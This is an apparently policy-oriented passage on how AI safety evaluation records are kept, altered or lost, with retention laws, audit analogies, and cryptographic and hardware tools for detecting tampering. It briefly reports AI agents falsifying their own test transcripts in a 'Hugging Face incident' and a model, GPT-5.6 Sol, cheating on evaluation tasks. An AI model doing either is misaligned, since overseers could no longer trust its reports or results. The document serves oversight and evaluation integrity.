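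### Missing runs and altered scores

An assessor or developer can mislead readers without writing anything false by choosing which runs to report. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. In a batch of 20 attempts, the chance of no successes is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. A developer that runs five such batches has a 48% chance of getting at least one with no successes. It could then truthfully report that the model failed 20 times out of 20, although the full record of 100 attempts would probably contain about ten successes.

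Reporting only the best score from several variants can also make a model look more capable than it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before it released Llama 4. LMArena disputed several of the paper's findings, but chance alone can inflate the best score. If 27 equally good variants had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many variants the developer tried.

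The best protection against selective reporting is for the assessor to write down, before testing, how many runs it will do and what would justify excluding one. A rule made after seeing the scores is hard to distinguish from an excuse for dropping unwanted results. Even when there is a good reason to exclude a run, such as a computer crash halfway through, the assessor should keep the run in the record and give the reason.

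Somebody could also edit a transcript. In the clearest documented case, the Hugging Face incident, some of the AI agents under test falsified their own transcripts. Developers therefore need to collect transcripts somewhere the model can't reach, even if they trust all their staff.

Scores are easier to change than transcripts, and assessors often have good reason to change them. An assessor may mark a task as solved, later read the transcript and discover that the model cheated, and change the mark to failed. If the record contains only the final mark, nobody can distinguish this correction from a change made to please a client. The record should keep both marks, with the date of the change, who made it and why.

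### Between the results and the public statement

An assessor may soften its findings while drafting its report. The Hugging Face investigators disclosed that they had changed their report's tone after OpenAI commented. Nobody has published the drafts, so readers cannot judge how much the tone changed.

Keeping every draft might make assessors less frank, since a regulator or a court could read their first thoughts. It would probably be enough to keep the draft the assessor sent to the developer, the developer's comments and the final text. Those three documents would show which changes the developer asked for and which were made, while the assessor's earlier notes could stay private.

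Evidence redacted from the public version of an evaluation record can still be kept in the full record. The harm from redaction depends on whether anyone outside the developer can see the unredacted version. If only the developer can, readers must trust the developer about both the finding and the reasons for hiding the evidence.

A developer can also change a web page after publication. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), an entry in a commercial database of companies' policy pages, reports that OpenAI altered its safety page on 5 September 2026 so that several system cards no longer appeared in the initial list. Readers could still find them by clicking "Load more", and the service rated the change as minor. It recorded small changes to the system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on the same day. These changes were harmless, but outsiders can show this only because the service had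 kept the earlier copy. If OpenAI had deleted a bad test result, the same comparison would have exposed it. The entry's summary first describes the system cards as removed and then explains that they had only moved, so a person still has to read through the list of changes.

Finally, the files may disappear. The Hugging Face investigators lost evidence because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and technical resets had erased some of the agents' work. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either to hide anything, but investigators lose a log whether someone destroys it on purpose or a computer deletes it automatically after 30 days. A duty to preserve files therefore has to begin when the test does, before anyone suspects a problem.

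### Anthropic's ASL-4 commitment

The meaning of a result also changes if the developer rewrites the standard used to judge it. A model that fails under one version of a safety framework may pass under the next without any change to the model or the test.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Lovely, a freelance journalist, reported that Anthropic still hadn't published the promised definition of ASL-4.

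Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels work. It later added that its current policy did state the capabilities that would require ASL-4. The company also objected to the suggestion that it could change its commitments whenever it liked. The chief executive and another senior officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to hold the company to account. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was nearing the next level, and that the current policy didn't cover them in the same detail.

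Both sides are partly right. Anthropic did replace a specific promise with a weaker one, but it did so about seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, so it wasn't lowering the standard after seeing the model's results. Whether the model had reached ASL-3 is also debatable, since Anthropic described the safeguards as precautionary. The complaint about secrecy is even weaker. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website didn't mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. A determined reader could find the change, though most people who check a company's promises will read only the list.

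A change made shortly before the release may matter more. Another reader commented that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week earlier, and Lovely agreed that this was the more significant retreat. A company that changes a rule at the last minute may have discovered that the rule is badly written or that it can't comply. Outsiders can't tell which unless they have both versions of the rule, the date of the change and a reason they can check against the facts.

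State laws in Illinois and New York now require a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore relax a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day, and publish the justification weeks later. A better law would require publication before the change took effect, except in emergencies.

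### Correction and concealment

Honest assessors make mistakes, and treating every change as suspicious would discourage them from admitting any. After publishing his article, Lovely added a further reply from Anthropic and clarified that the marked-up PDF discussed the dropped promise. He disclosed these changes in a note near the top, so readers know what he changed even if they disagree with the word "quietly" in his title.

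A good correction to an evaluation would keep the old version available and give the date, the reason and the effect on the conclusion. It would also be sent to the people who relied on the first version, such as a regulator that had reviewed the model's release. People who conceal a change usually leave out one of these things. Proving that a developer replaced a page without notice is much easier than proving why, so the law should require the same notice for every material change and should not depend on proof of bad intent.

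No public case appears to prove that a frontier developer or an outside assessor falsified a safety evaluation by inventing a score or secretly editing a transcript. The nearest thing to an admission concerns Llama 4's performance scores. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released the model, told the *Financial Times* after leaving that the results had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. That would be serious misrepresentation, but it isn't the same as inventing scores.

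The absence of proven falsification is only mildly reassuring, because hardly anyone outside the developers sees enough of the record to detect it. Auditors in Gujarat reported false pollution readings for years before Duflo and colleagues measured the problem by sending a second team to the same plants. Frontier AI has no equivalent programme of repeat checks. The documented problems are selection, mismatched versions and poorly announced changes, so record-keeping rules should deal with those first. These rules would also make outright fraud easier to find.

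### Who has to keep what, and for how long

| Rule | Who keeps it | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditor | Information given to the audited company, and documents needed to show the basis of the results | 10 years |
| California SB 813 | Designated assessor (IVO) | Anything it redacts from its annual report to the state | 5 years |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Anything it redacts from the documents it must publish | 5 years |
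| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | The unredacted audit report | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Anything it redacts from the documents it must publish | 5 years |
| EU Code of Practice, transparency chapter | Developers that signed it | Model documentation, including earlier versions | 10 years after the model goes on the market |

California's AB 1405 comes closest to requiring an assessor to keep a full record. Mondaq summarises the duty as covering all audit reports and supporting documentation. The act's wording, reproduced by CalMatters, is narrower and covers documents "necessary to demonstrate the basis of the results". An auditor that leaves out ten failed runs of a hundred might argue that it can delete them because the results rest on the other ninety. The act does require the report to describe material gaps in the evidence,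 which makes that argument harder. It doesn't specify when the ten-year retention period begins.

The duty also applies only to covered audits, which may not include tests of a model's abilities. In that case, an assessor that ran such a test could delete the transcripts the day after it published the results, unless its contract required it to keep them.

In the chaptered text of SB 813, the five-year rule covers only what an assessor redacts from its annual report on its own methods, governance and funding, not its audit files. The act deals with those files elsewhere. When California's Government Operations Agency writes its procedures for suspending an assessor, it must consider failure to keep adequate documentation and material misrepresentations in audit reports. The agency could use those procedures to set a proper standard for records.

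In Illinois, the developer keeps the audit report, and the act sets no period for the auditor to keep its working papers. The text on the Illinois General Assembly's website allows the developer to restrict the auditor's note-taking, to stop it from copying, keeping or removing material, and to require it to do all its reading on the developer's premises. These limits protect real secrets, but they could leave an auditor unable to defend its conclusions two years later, because the company it criticised would hold the evidence.

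Under the act, the developer sends Illinois officials a redacted copy of the audit report, although some accounts say they receive the full report. The access that officials can request is also subject to redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted versions "in the possession of" officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the act doesn't clearly entitle them to any. If the developer insists on its redactions, officials may be unable to check whether the redactions are justified.

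New York nearly adopted the strongest rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025, published on the New York State Senate website, would have made developers record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a similar duty to keep the safety protocol, with the dates of any revisions.

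The statute that the governor signed in December 2025 still included a duty to keep replicable test records, according to the National Law Review. That duty never took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor had negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one without this duty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The amendment simplified the rules for companies, but outsiders lost the only American provision that would have required developers to keep enough detail to repeat a test.

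The EU requires developers of the most capable models to document their evaluation strategies and results, and the AI Office can request the documents. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* refers those developers to Measure 10.1 of the Code's safety chapter for the details. The safety chapter, reproduced as *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life, so the documents should cover more than the weeks before release.

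Freshfields explains that the transparency chapter also requires developers to control the quality of their model documentation, keep it as evidence of compliance and protect it from "unintended alterations". That phrase fits a corrupted file or an employee's mistake better than a deliberate change approved by management. The rule doesn't bind xAI or Meta, because neither signed that chapter. However, the AI Act itself lets the Commission fine any provider of a general-purpose model that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

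### How financial auditors close their files

Financial auditing faced the same problem after Arthur Andersen's staff shredded documents about Enron in 2001. Auditors of American public companies now follow detailed documentation rules, set mainly by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit regulator that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created.

The audit file must be complete enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what the team did, what evidence it found and why it reached its conclusions. It must show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when. It must include significant evidence that contradicts the conclusions. An assessor of AI models under the same rule would have to keep the test runs that didn't fit its findings.

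The auditor then has to close the file within 14 days of releasing its report, a limit the board has cut from 45. After that deadline the auditor may not delete anything. It may add a document, but must record the date, the name of the person who prepared the addition and the reason for it. The auditor must keep the file for seven years.

An auditor who knowingly and wilfully breaks the federal rules on keeping audit papers can go to prison for up to ten years. Anyone who falsifies or destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

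| Rule | Auditors of US public companies | AI law at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date on which the file closes | 14 days after the report's release | None |
| Deletion after that date | Forbidden | No general ban; retention duties protect some documents |
| Later additions | Must carry a date, a name and a reason | No rule for evaluation files |
| Evidence against the conclusion | Must stay in the file if significant | No express rule |
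| Time for which the file must survive | 7 years | 10 years for covered audits in California; none for many model tests |
| Criminal penalties for falsification | Yes | None specific to AI evaluations |

The retention period is therefore the one point on which AI law can be stricter. It is also the least useful on its own, because an auditor could secretly rewrite a file in the first month and then keep it for ten years.

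The federal offence of falsifying records to obstruct an investigation applies to any business, so an AI developer that doctored its test results to mislead a federal agency could be prosecuted. Prosecutors would have to prove intent and a connection to a federal matter. The offence may not cover a developer that misled only its customers or a state regulator, although ordinary fraud laws might.

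State AI laws rely on civil penalties and the loss of an auditor's registration. New York and Illinois both forbid developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. In California, the 2025 version of AB 1405 would have prohibited an auditor from "knowingly making a material misrepresentation" in a report, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Legislators removed that prohibition from the final act, which requires a signed statement that the audit followed the act's rules. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after the agency gives it a chance to fix or contest the problem.

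Accounting firms' professional standards may supply some of the missing rules. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow attestation standards that require them to close the file within 60 days of the report's release and then forbid deletion until the retention period ends. A specialist evaluator that registers under the same act would have no equivalent deadline. Illinois requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", so a court might expect similar documentation there, although the developer's right to restrict note-taking would make it harder to produce.

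Some auditors alter records despite strict rules. In 2016 the oversight board fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million for issuing false audit reports and then altering documents to hide this from inspectors. The rules helped in that case because the firm had a file it wasn't allowed to change and inspectors examined it. California's Government Operations Agency could add a closing date and a ban on deletion to its standards for AI auditors without a new statute, but it would still need someone to inspect the files.

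## Technical ways to make alteration detectable

Inspectors who open an audit file months after the auditor closed it need a way to tell whether anyone has changed it since. AI transcripts are often too dangerous or commercially sensitive to copy widely, so inspectors may have no copy to compare the file with. Cryptography lets them detect a change without one. The simplest tools cost almost nothing, and the most elaborate can also show that a particular model produced a particular result.

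### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added it begins with ef537f25. There are 2<sup>256</sup> possible hashes, so in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash.

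An assessor can send a regulator the hash of its transcripts on the day of the test. If the regulator hashes the transcripts a year later and the two hashes match, nobody has changed a character. An ordinary laptop could hash the 26 gigabytes estimated earlier for the Hugging Face transcripts in a minute or two. A hash stored only beside the file is useless against tampering, because whoever edits the file can also replace the hash. A hash also can't restore a deleted file, so rules on keeping records still matter.

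A digital signature shows who approved a file. The assessor keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software combines the private key with the file's hash to make the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A developer therefore couldn't edit a signed report and pass it off as the assessor's own. But anyone who stole the private key could sign files as the assessor, and the assessor could rewrite a report, backdate it and sign it again.

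A trusted timestamp prevents that kind of backdating. The assessor sends the file's hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the file. The signature proves that the file existed by then. *Mandato* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, notes that EU law presumes the integrity of records that carry a timestamp from an officially qualified service. In a European dispute, whoever claimed that the record had changed would then probably have to prove it.

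An assessor can also hash its plan before the test and publish the hash, which cryptographers call a commitment. Nobody can read the plan from the hash, but once the assessor reveals the plan, anyone can check that it is the original. If METR had published a hash of its rule on cheating before testing GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have proved that it hadn't chosen the rule after seeing the results. If a plan is short enough to guess, the assessor should add a long random number to the plan before hashing it. Otherwise, a developer could hash plausible plans until one matched.

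A dishonest assessor could commit to several plans and later reveal only the one that suited the results. A commitment is therefore convincing only if outsiders can see every other commitment the assessor has made.

### One root for 1,024 transcripts

A Merkle tree lets someone check a single transcript without having all the others, which they would need if the assessor had hashed the transcripts as one large file. With 1,024 transcripts, the assessor first hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. Repeating the pairing leaves 256, then 128, and so on. After ten rounds of pairing, one 32-byte hash remains, called the root.

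To prove that a transcript belongs to the record, the assessor supplies the transcript, its position and ten hashes, one from each round. The checker hashes the transcript, joins the result to the first of the ten hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the other nine. If the final hash equals the published root, the transcript is genuine. The ten hashes take up 320 bytes, and the checker never sees the other 1,023 transcripts. Doubling the number of transcripts adds only one hash to the proof, so proofs stay small even for very large records. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs only a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events.

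If somebody changes one word in one transcript, the hash of that transcript changes, and so do the ten hashes above it, including the root. The other 2,036 hashes stay the same. Someone who kept the whole tree can follow the mismatches down from the root to the altered transcript in ten steps, while someone who kept only the root can tell that the record has changed but not where.

A Merkle tree would also help with redacted reports. If METR had separately hashed each excerpt of raw reasoning in its private Hugging Face report and published the tree's root hash, readers could check the thirty excerpts that OpenAI let METR publish. An official who later saw the rest could check those too. However, the assessor has to divide the material before hashing it, because removing one sentence from a transcript changes its hash.

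### Why the log should be public

A root doesn't stop an assessor from making two records. The assessor could show the developer a mild one and the regulator a harsh one, each with a valid root and signature, and neither recipient would notice unless they compared records.

A public append-only log makes it possible to detect an assessor who keeps two records of the same evaluation. A record counts only if its root appears in the log, where anyone can read it and nobody can remove it. The log is itself a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly publishes a new root for the whole log with a short proof that the new version contains the old one unchanged. For both records to count, the assessor would have to enter both roots publicly and explain why one evaluation has two entries. *Right to History* notes that Certificate Transparency, which lets browsers detect false website certificates, already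 protects billions of certificates in this way.

The operator could also cheat by showing different people different versions of the log, but independent witnesses can catch this by comparing the roots they receive. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a prototype that links and signs its records but has no public witnesses, so the paper calls it local evidence, not a transparency service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's tool for checking its cloud logs relies on trusting Amazon, so it doesn't help in a dispute with Amazon. For the same reason, someone other than OpenAI should run a log of tests on OpenAI's models.

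None of this helps if a transcript is already false when the assessor hashes it. A hash taken after some of the Hugging Face agents had falsified their transcripts would have preserved the false versions perfectly. The remedy is to hash each entry as it arrives and link it to the one before:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ r<sub>i</sub>)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If a separate computer receives the latest hash every few seconds, an agent that takes over the test machine can write false entries from then on, but it can't secretly change earlier ones. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies such methods to AI agents, credits Schneier and Kelsey with showing how to protect entries made before an intruder takes control.

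### Recording every attempt

If an assessor runs 1,100 tests and leaves out 76, a Merkle root for the remaining 1,024 transcripts will not reveal the omission. This is a serious gap because selective reporting is among the best-documented problems with AI results.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Discovery Certification Protocol for testing claims that an AI research agent has discovered something. Its record-keeping would also suit safety tests. Before the main run, the researchers register the task, model, tools, budget, scoring rules, stopping rule and statistical analysis. They seal this registration before anyone opens a private result. Every attempt that starts then stays in a ledger, including those that time out, crash or produce invalid output. The agent's final answers are also fixed before the scores come back, so nobody can swap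 an answer after seeing its score.

A clean result is stronger evidence when it comes from more attempts. If n independent attempts produce no successes, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 99% confidence is 1 − 0.01<sup>1/n</sup>. For the 96 attempts that Ning and colleagues registered in several of their audits, that is 4.7%. For 20 attempts it is 20.6%, so even an accurate report that a model failed a dangerous task all 20 times is weak reassurance. If a developer ran five such batches and published only the clean one, the calculation would be wrong, and the ledger would show the other four. Even an accurate record of 96 failures can miss a rare ability, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 38% chance of failing every attempt.

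The ledger works only if the tester can't start a run without creating an entry. An assessor that keeps its own ledger could practise before registering a run. Ning and colleagues therefore want an independent authority to approve the registration, hold the secret test and record evidence outside the tester's control before the run begins. For a safety test, the authority could release the questions only after a numbered entry has been created, or the developer's computers could issue a numbered receipt for every run an outside assessor starts. The developer's receipts wouldn't be enough when the developer is testing its own model.

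Ning and colleagues haven't yet put this independent part into practice. They collected and checked their own records, and none of their audits received a formal certificate. One audit used 504 model sessions and cost $61.13, which suggests that the approach is affordable. They amended one rule about timeouts during the work and reported the decision under both versions.

In their audits, Ning and colleagues could record only the model name that the provider, DeepSeek, reported, and for one model DeepSeek gave no version of the weights. Even a ledger that works perfectly can therefore contain the wrong model name.

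### Attestation by secure hardware

Some chips can create a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the owner of the computer can't look into. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside and signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to check which program is running before sending it any secrets.

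Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an evaluation system on this idea. It works in three steps:

1. The developer may first shrink its model inside an enclave to make it small enough to test. The enclave attests that the small model came from the large one.
2. The developer and auditor check the enclave's attestation, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and attests to one result, linked to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The attestation goes into a public log.
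3. Customers use the model in another enclave, which attests that each reply came from a model with that audit result.

The design has six security goals. The attestation must identify the exact model and the exact version of the audit. The weights and questions must stay secret, and outsiders must be able to rebuild and inspect the enclave's software. The enclave must retain nothing from one user to the next, and a customer must be able to check that a reply came from the audited model. Schnabl and colleagues assume that attackers may intercept network traffic, control the host computer, copy its memory or restore it to an earlier state. They don't try to prevent attacks that only shut the service down. Everyone has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, which for their prototype was Amazon.

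The test used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is very small by frontier standards. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The enclave ran on ordinary processors, without the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
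|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, same number of processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same processing power without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 21.7, but its table shows that this is the ratio between an ordinary processor with no enclave and the GPU. The lower accuracy comes mostly from compressing the model, so the enclave did little harm to the result. Speed is the main obstacle, because at 1.84 tokens per second a model would need about a month to write a transcript of five million tokens.

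Newer hardware has removed much of that obstacle. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU widely used for AI. Citing earlier measurements, they put the computing overhead below 5%. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that such enclaves couldn't spread a large model across several GPUs. By August 2026, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips could encrypt the links between GPUs and attest to the whole multi-GPU system, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

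In the Gemini pilot, the evaluators didn't want Google to see their questions, and Google didn't want them to see its weights. Both sides checked the attestation and uploaded their material, and both had to approve any program before it ran. Each could hide parts of its code from the other, but the hidden parts could call only approved functions that couldn't send data out of the enclave. One test used private questions from MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, together with AVERI. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another on harmful content in a local context.

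Most of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, so its claim to be the first of its kind comes from interested parties. Google also owned the model and the cloud computers, so the evaluators depended more on the chips than they would have with a neutral host. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud company and a chip maker could work together to defeat the protections, and that nobody outside the chip maker can inspect the lowest layer of its software.

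Researchers have also broken enclaves without the manufacturer's help. Schnabl and colleagues cite several such attacks and suggest running the same audit on chips from different makers. An attacker would then have to compromise every chip to fake a result, but a leak from any one of them would expose the model's weights and the audit questions.

Secrecy also disadvantages the assessor, because in both designs the enclave releases only overall scores. An assessor who received only a score might have counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success. The enclave could preserve the evidence for a later dispute by encrypting the transcripts so that only a regulator could open them.

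### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip. The developer publishes a hash of its secret weights and proves that a model with exactly those weights gave a particular answer to a particular question. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first general demonstration of cryptographic proofs for whole evaluations. Its software turns a model into a list of arithmetic conditions that hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. The developer runs the test as usual, then generates a proof for each answer. The developer can publish all the proofs or combine them into one that reveals only the final score. Later, a customer who doubts a reply can challenge the developer to prove that the reply came from the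 model with the published hash.

Proofs took much longer to make than to check. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, making one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes), and checking it took 2.69 seconds. The developer would need a proof for every token the model wrote.

Researchers have since made proofs far faster:

| Model | Parameters | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
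|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT (2024) | 250,000 | One token | 2,781 seconds | Yes |
| Llama 2, with zkLLM | 7 billion | One pass through the model | 388 seconds in one test | Yes |
| Qwen2.5, with Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion, of which 16.15 billion work on each token | By default, one token after up to 1,024 tokens of text | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | Yes |

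The figure for zkLLM comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that the same system took 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens with a model of the same size, still 341 times as long as running the model normally. The two tests probably differed in hardware and which steps they timed, so comparisons between systems are rough.

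Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the largest model for which anyone had published such a proof by late 2026. Anthropic's FlashProve system produced the proof. This account relies on Solberg (2026) in *Sable*; Solberg works for a competitor, MoonMath.ai. Maverick uses only a small part of its network for each token, so the calculation is about half as large as the one for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a run with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but it proves only a sample of the model's layers. If a check covered 8 of 80 layers, cheating in a single layer would go undetected 90% of the time.

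Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so proving a thousand short answers might cost $64. At the same rate, a five-million-token transcript from a long agent test would cost about $78, and the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation would cost about $100,000. The true cost would be higher because the work grows faster than the length of the text. Solberg's longest proof covered only 16,384 tokens.

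All the language models in these tests are open, so an assessor who doubted a result could download the model and check. Proofs would be most valuable for closed models, where they must hide the weights. Sable doesn't hide them, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model completely. FlashProve does, but it doesn't check the random choices a model normally makes when it writes, and it would accept a truncated reply.

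Sable's proofs cover a modified version of the model rather than the original. Computers normally run AI models with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly from one machine to another, so Sable uses a version that works entirely in whole numbers. That version picked the same next token as the original Qwen2.5 model 86.3% of the time. A developer would have to sell the whole-number version for the proof to apply to the model its customers use.

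### What the tools leave open

| Tool | What it proves | Would it expose omitted runs? | Would it expose a different model in the public product? | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the one somebody hashed earlier | No | No | Whoever kept the hash |
| Signature | The holder of a key approved the file | No | No | The security of the key |
| Timestamp | The file existed by a certain time | No | No | The timestamp service |
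| Published commitment | The plan didn't change after the test began | Only if it fixes the number of runs and outsiders can count them | No | That there was no second plan |
| Merkle root in a public log | Everyone can check against the same record | No | No | The log's witnesses |
| Registration and ledger | The report accounts for every recorded start | Yes, if an outsider records the starts | No | The outsider |
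| Secure hardware | A known program and model produced the result | No | Only if the product runs in an enclave too | The chip maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Known weights produced the answer | No | Only for replies that come with a proof | The mathematics and the software |

A developer could run a test ten times in an enclave, get ten valid attestations and publish only the best result. Test results backed by hardware attestations or proofs therefore need to be recorded in a ledger as much as paper records do.

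None of these tools can show whether a test is good. If the questions leaked into the training data, a proof will confirm the inflated score. If the assessor gave the model poor tools, too little time or a clumsy prompt, the attestation will confirm that the model failed, but not show that it would have succeeded under better conditions. South and colleagues say that a proven evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) likewise says that when AI scores grant applications, attestation can show which model and scoring guide an agency used, but not whether the decision was fair.

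An assessor that publishes an attestation should state alongside it how hard the assessor tried to draw out the model's abilities, because "cryptographically verified" sounds even more reassuring than "independently tested".

Verifying that the public product runs the tested model is technically possible but uncommon. The developer has to serve customers from enclaves or attach proofs to the model's replies. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents an enclave-based service and that Google's Gemini API doesn't offer one, though Bicakci notes that Anthropic has published a technical approach to it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that Microsoft is working with OpenAI on such systems, and Amazon with Anthropic, but that a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and working products. For now, customers mostly have to take the developer's word that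 they are getting the model the assessor tested.

### What evaluators use today

Inexpensive, mature tools for detecting alteration already exist. Software companies sign their releases and record them in public logs, and *NovaFabric* describes its signing methods as established work applied to a new kind of record. Even so, some new evaluation software leaves these tools out. In *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) present a common format for testing AI agents and state that its reports are unsigned, so anyone who handles them could edit them. They plan to add hashes, signatures and sealed test files. Their software is experimental and has seen no large-scale use outside their own tests, so this example doesn't show how common the problem is.

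Secure hardware has reached the pilot stage. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tried an early version of the system behind the Gemini tests, using the 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows of data. Within two years, the system had progressed to testing a commercial Google model on a private benchmark. But that model, Flash Lite, is one of Google's smaller ones, and the tests consisted of prompts and answers. An agent that needs many tools or the live internet would be harder to isolate. Zero-knowledge proofs are further behind, since the published examples prove individual calculations by open models, not a safety evaluation of a frontier model.

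METR and other assessors may already sign or timestamp their internal records. Outsiders could benefit only if the assessors published their public keys and hashes, which would reveal nothing confidential. AEF-1, the assessors' voluntary standard, could include a request that members publish them. California could make publication a condition of approval in the IVO criteria due by May 2027.

The timing of each record would matter more than the choice of software. An assessor should publish the hash of its plan before the first run and have the developer's system number each run as it starts. It should then put the root hash of the transcripts and draft report in a public log before the developer sees the draft. If the developer's comments then changed a finding, an official with access to the files could prove which version came first.

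## Who can dispute a finding and how

Readers could use a public log to confirm that METR's draft on GPT-5.6 Sol stayed the same after OpenAI read it, but they would have to look at the runs to judge whether METR was right to count cheating as failure. Few of the people who might object to a finding have a right to see the runs.

| Challenger | What it may see | What it can demand | Who decides |
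|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own model and data, and usually the draft report | In the EU, a chance to reply before a fine; elsewhere, whatever its contract allows | The assessor, or in the EU the Commission and then the Court of Justice |
| Second assessor | The published report and whatever the developer shares | Nothing, unless a regulator appoints it | Nobody; readers compare the two results |
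| Regulator | In the EU, the model and its documents; in Illinois, an audit report that the developer may redact | In the EU, deep access to the model; much less in American states | The regulator, subject to the courts |
| Court | Whatever evidence the parties produce | Relevant documents from either side | A judge or jury |
| Public | The published version | Nothing directly, though anyone can complain to a regulator | The regulator, if it acts on the complaint |

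### The developer's right to reply

Developers usually see a finding before anyone else does. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had accepted the same condition for its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Comments at this stage can make a report more accurate, because the developer may know that a tool was broken or that the assessor received the wrong version of the model. But outsiders can't tell which comments corrected a mistake and which asked for kinder wording. An assessor that controls its own conclusions could fix the mistakes and print the developer's remaining objections beside the finding.

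Developers have formal rights when the European Commission evaluates a model or proposes a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure and entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

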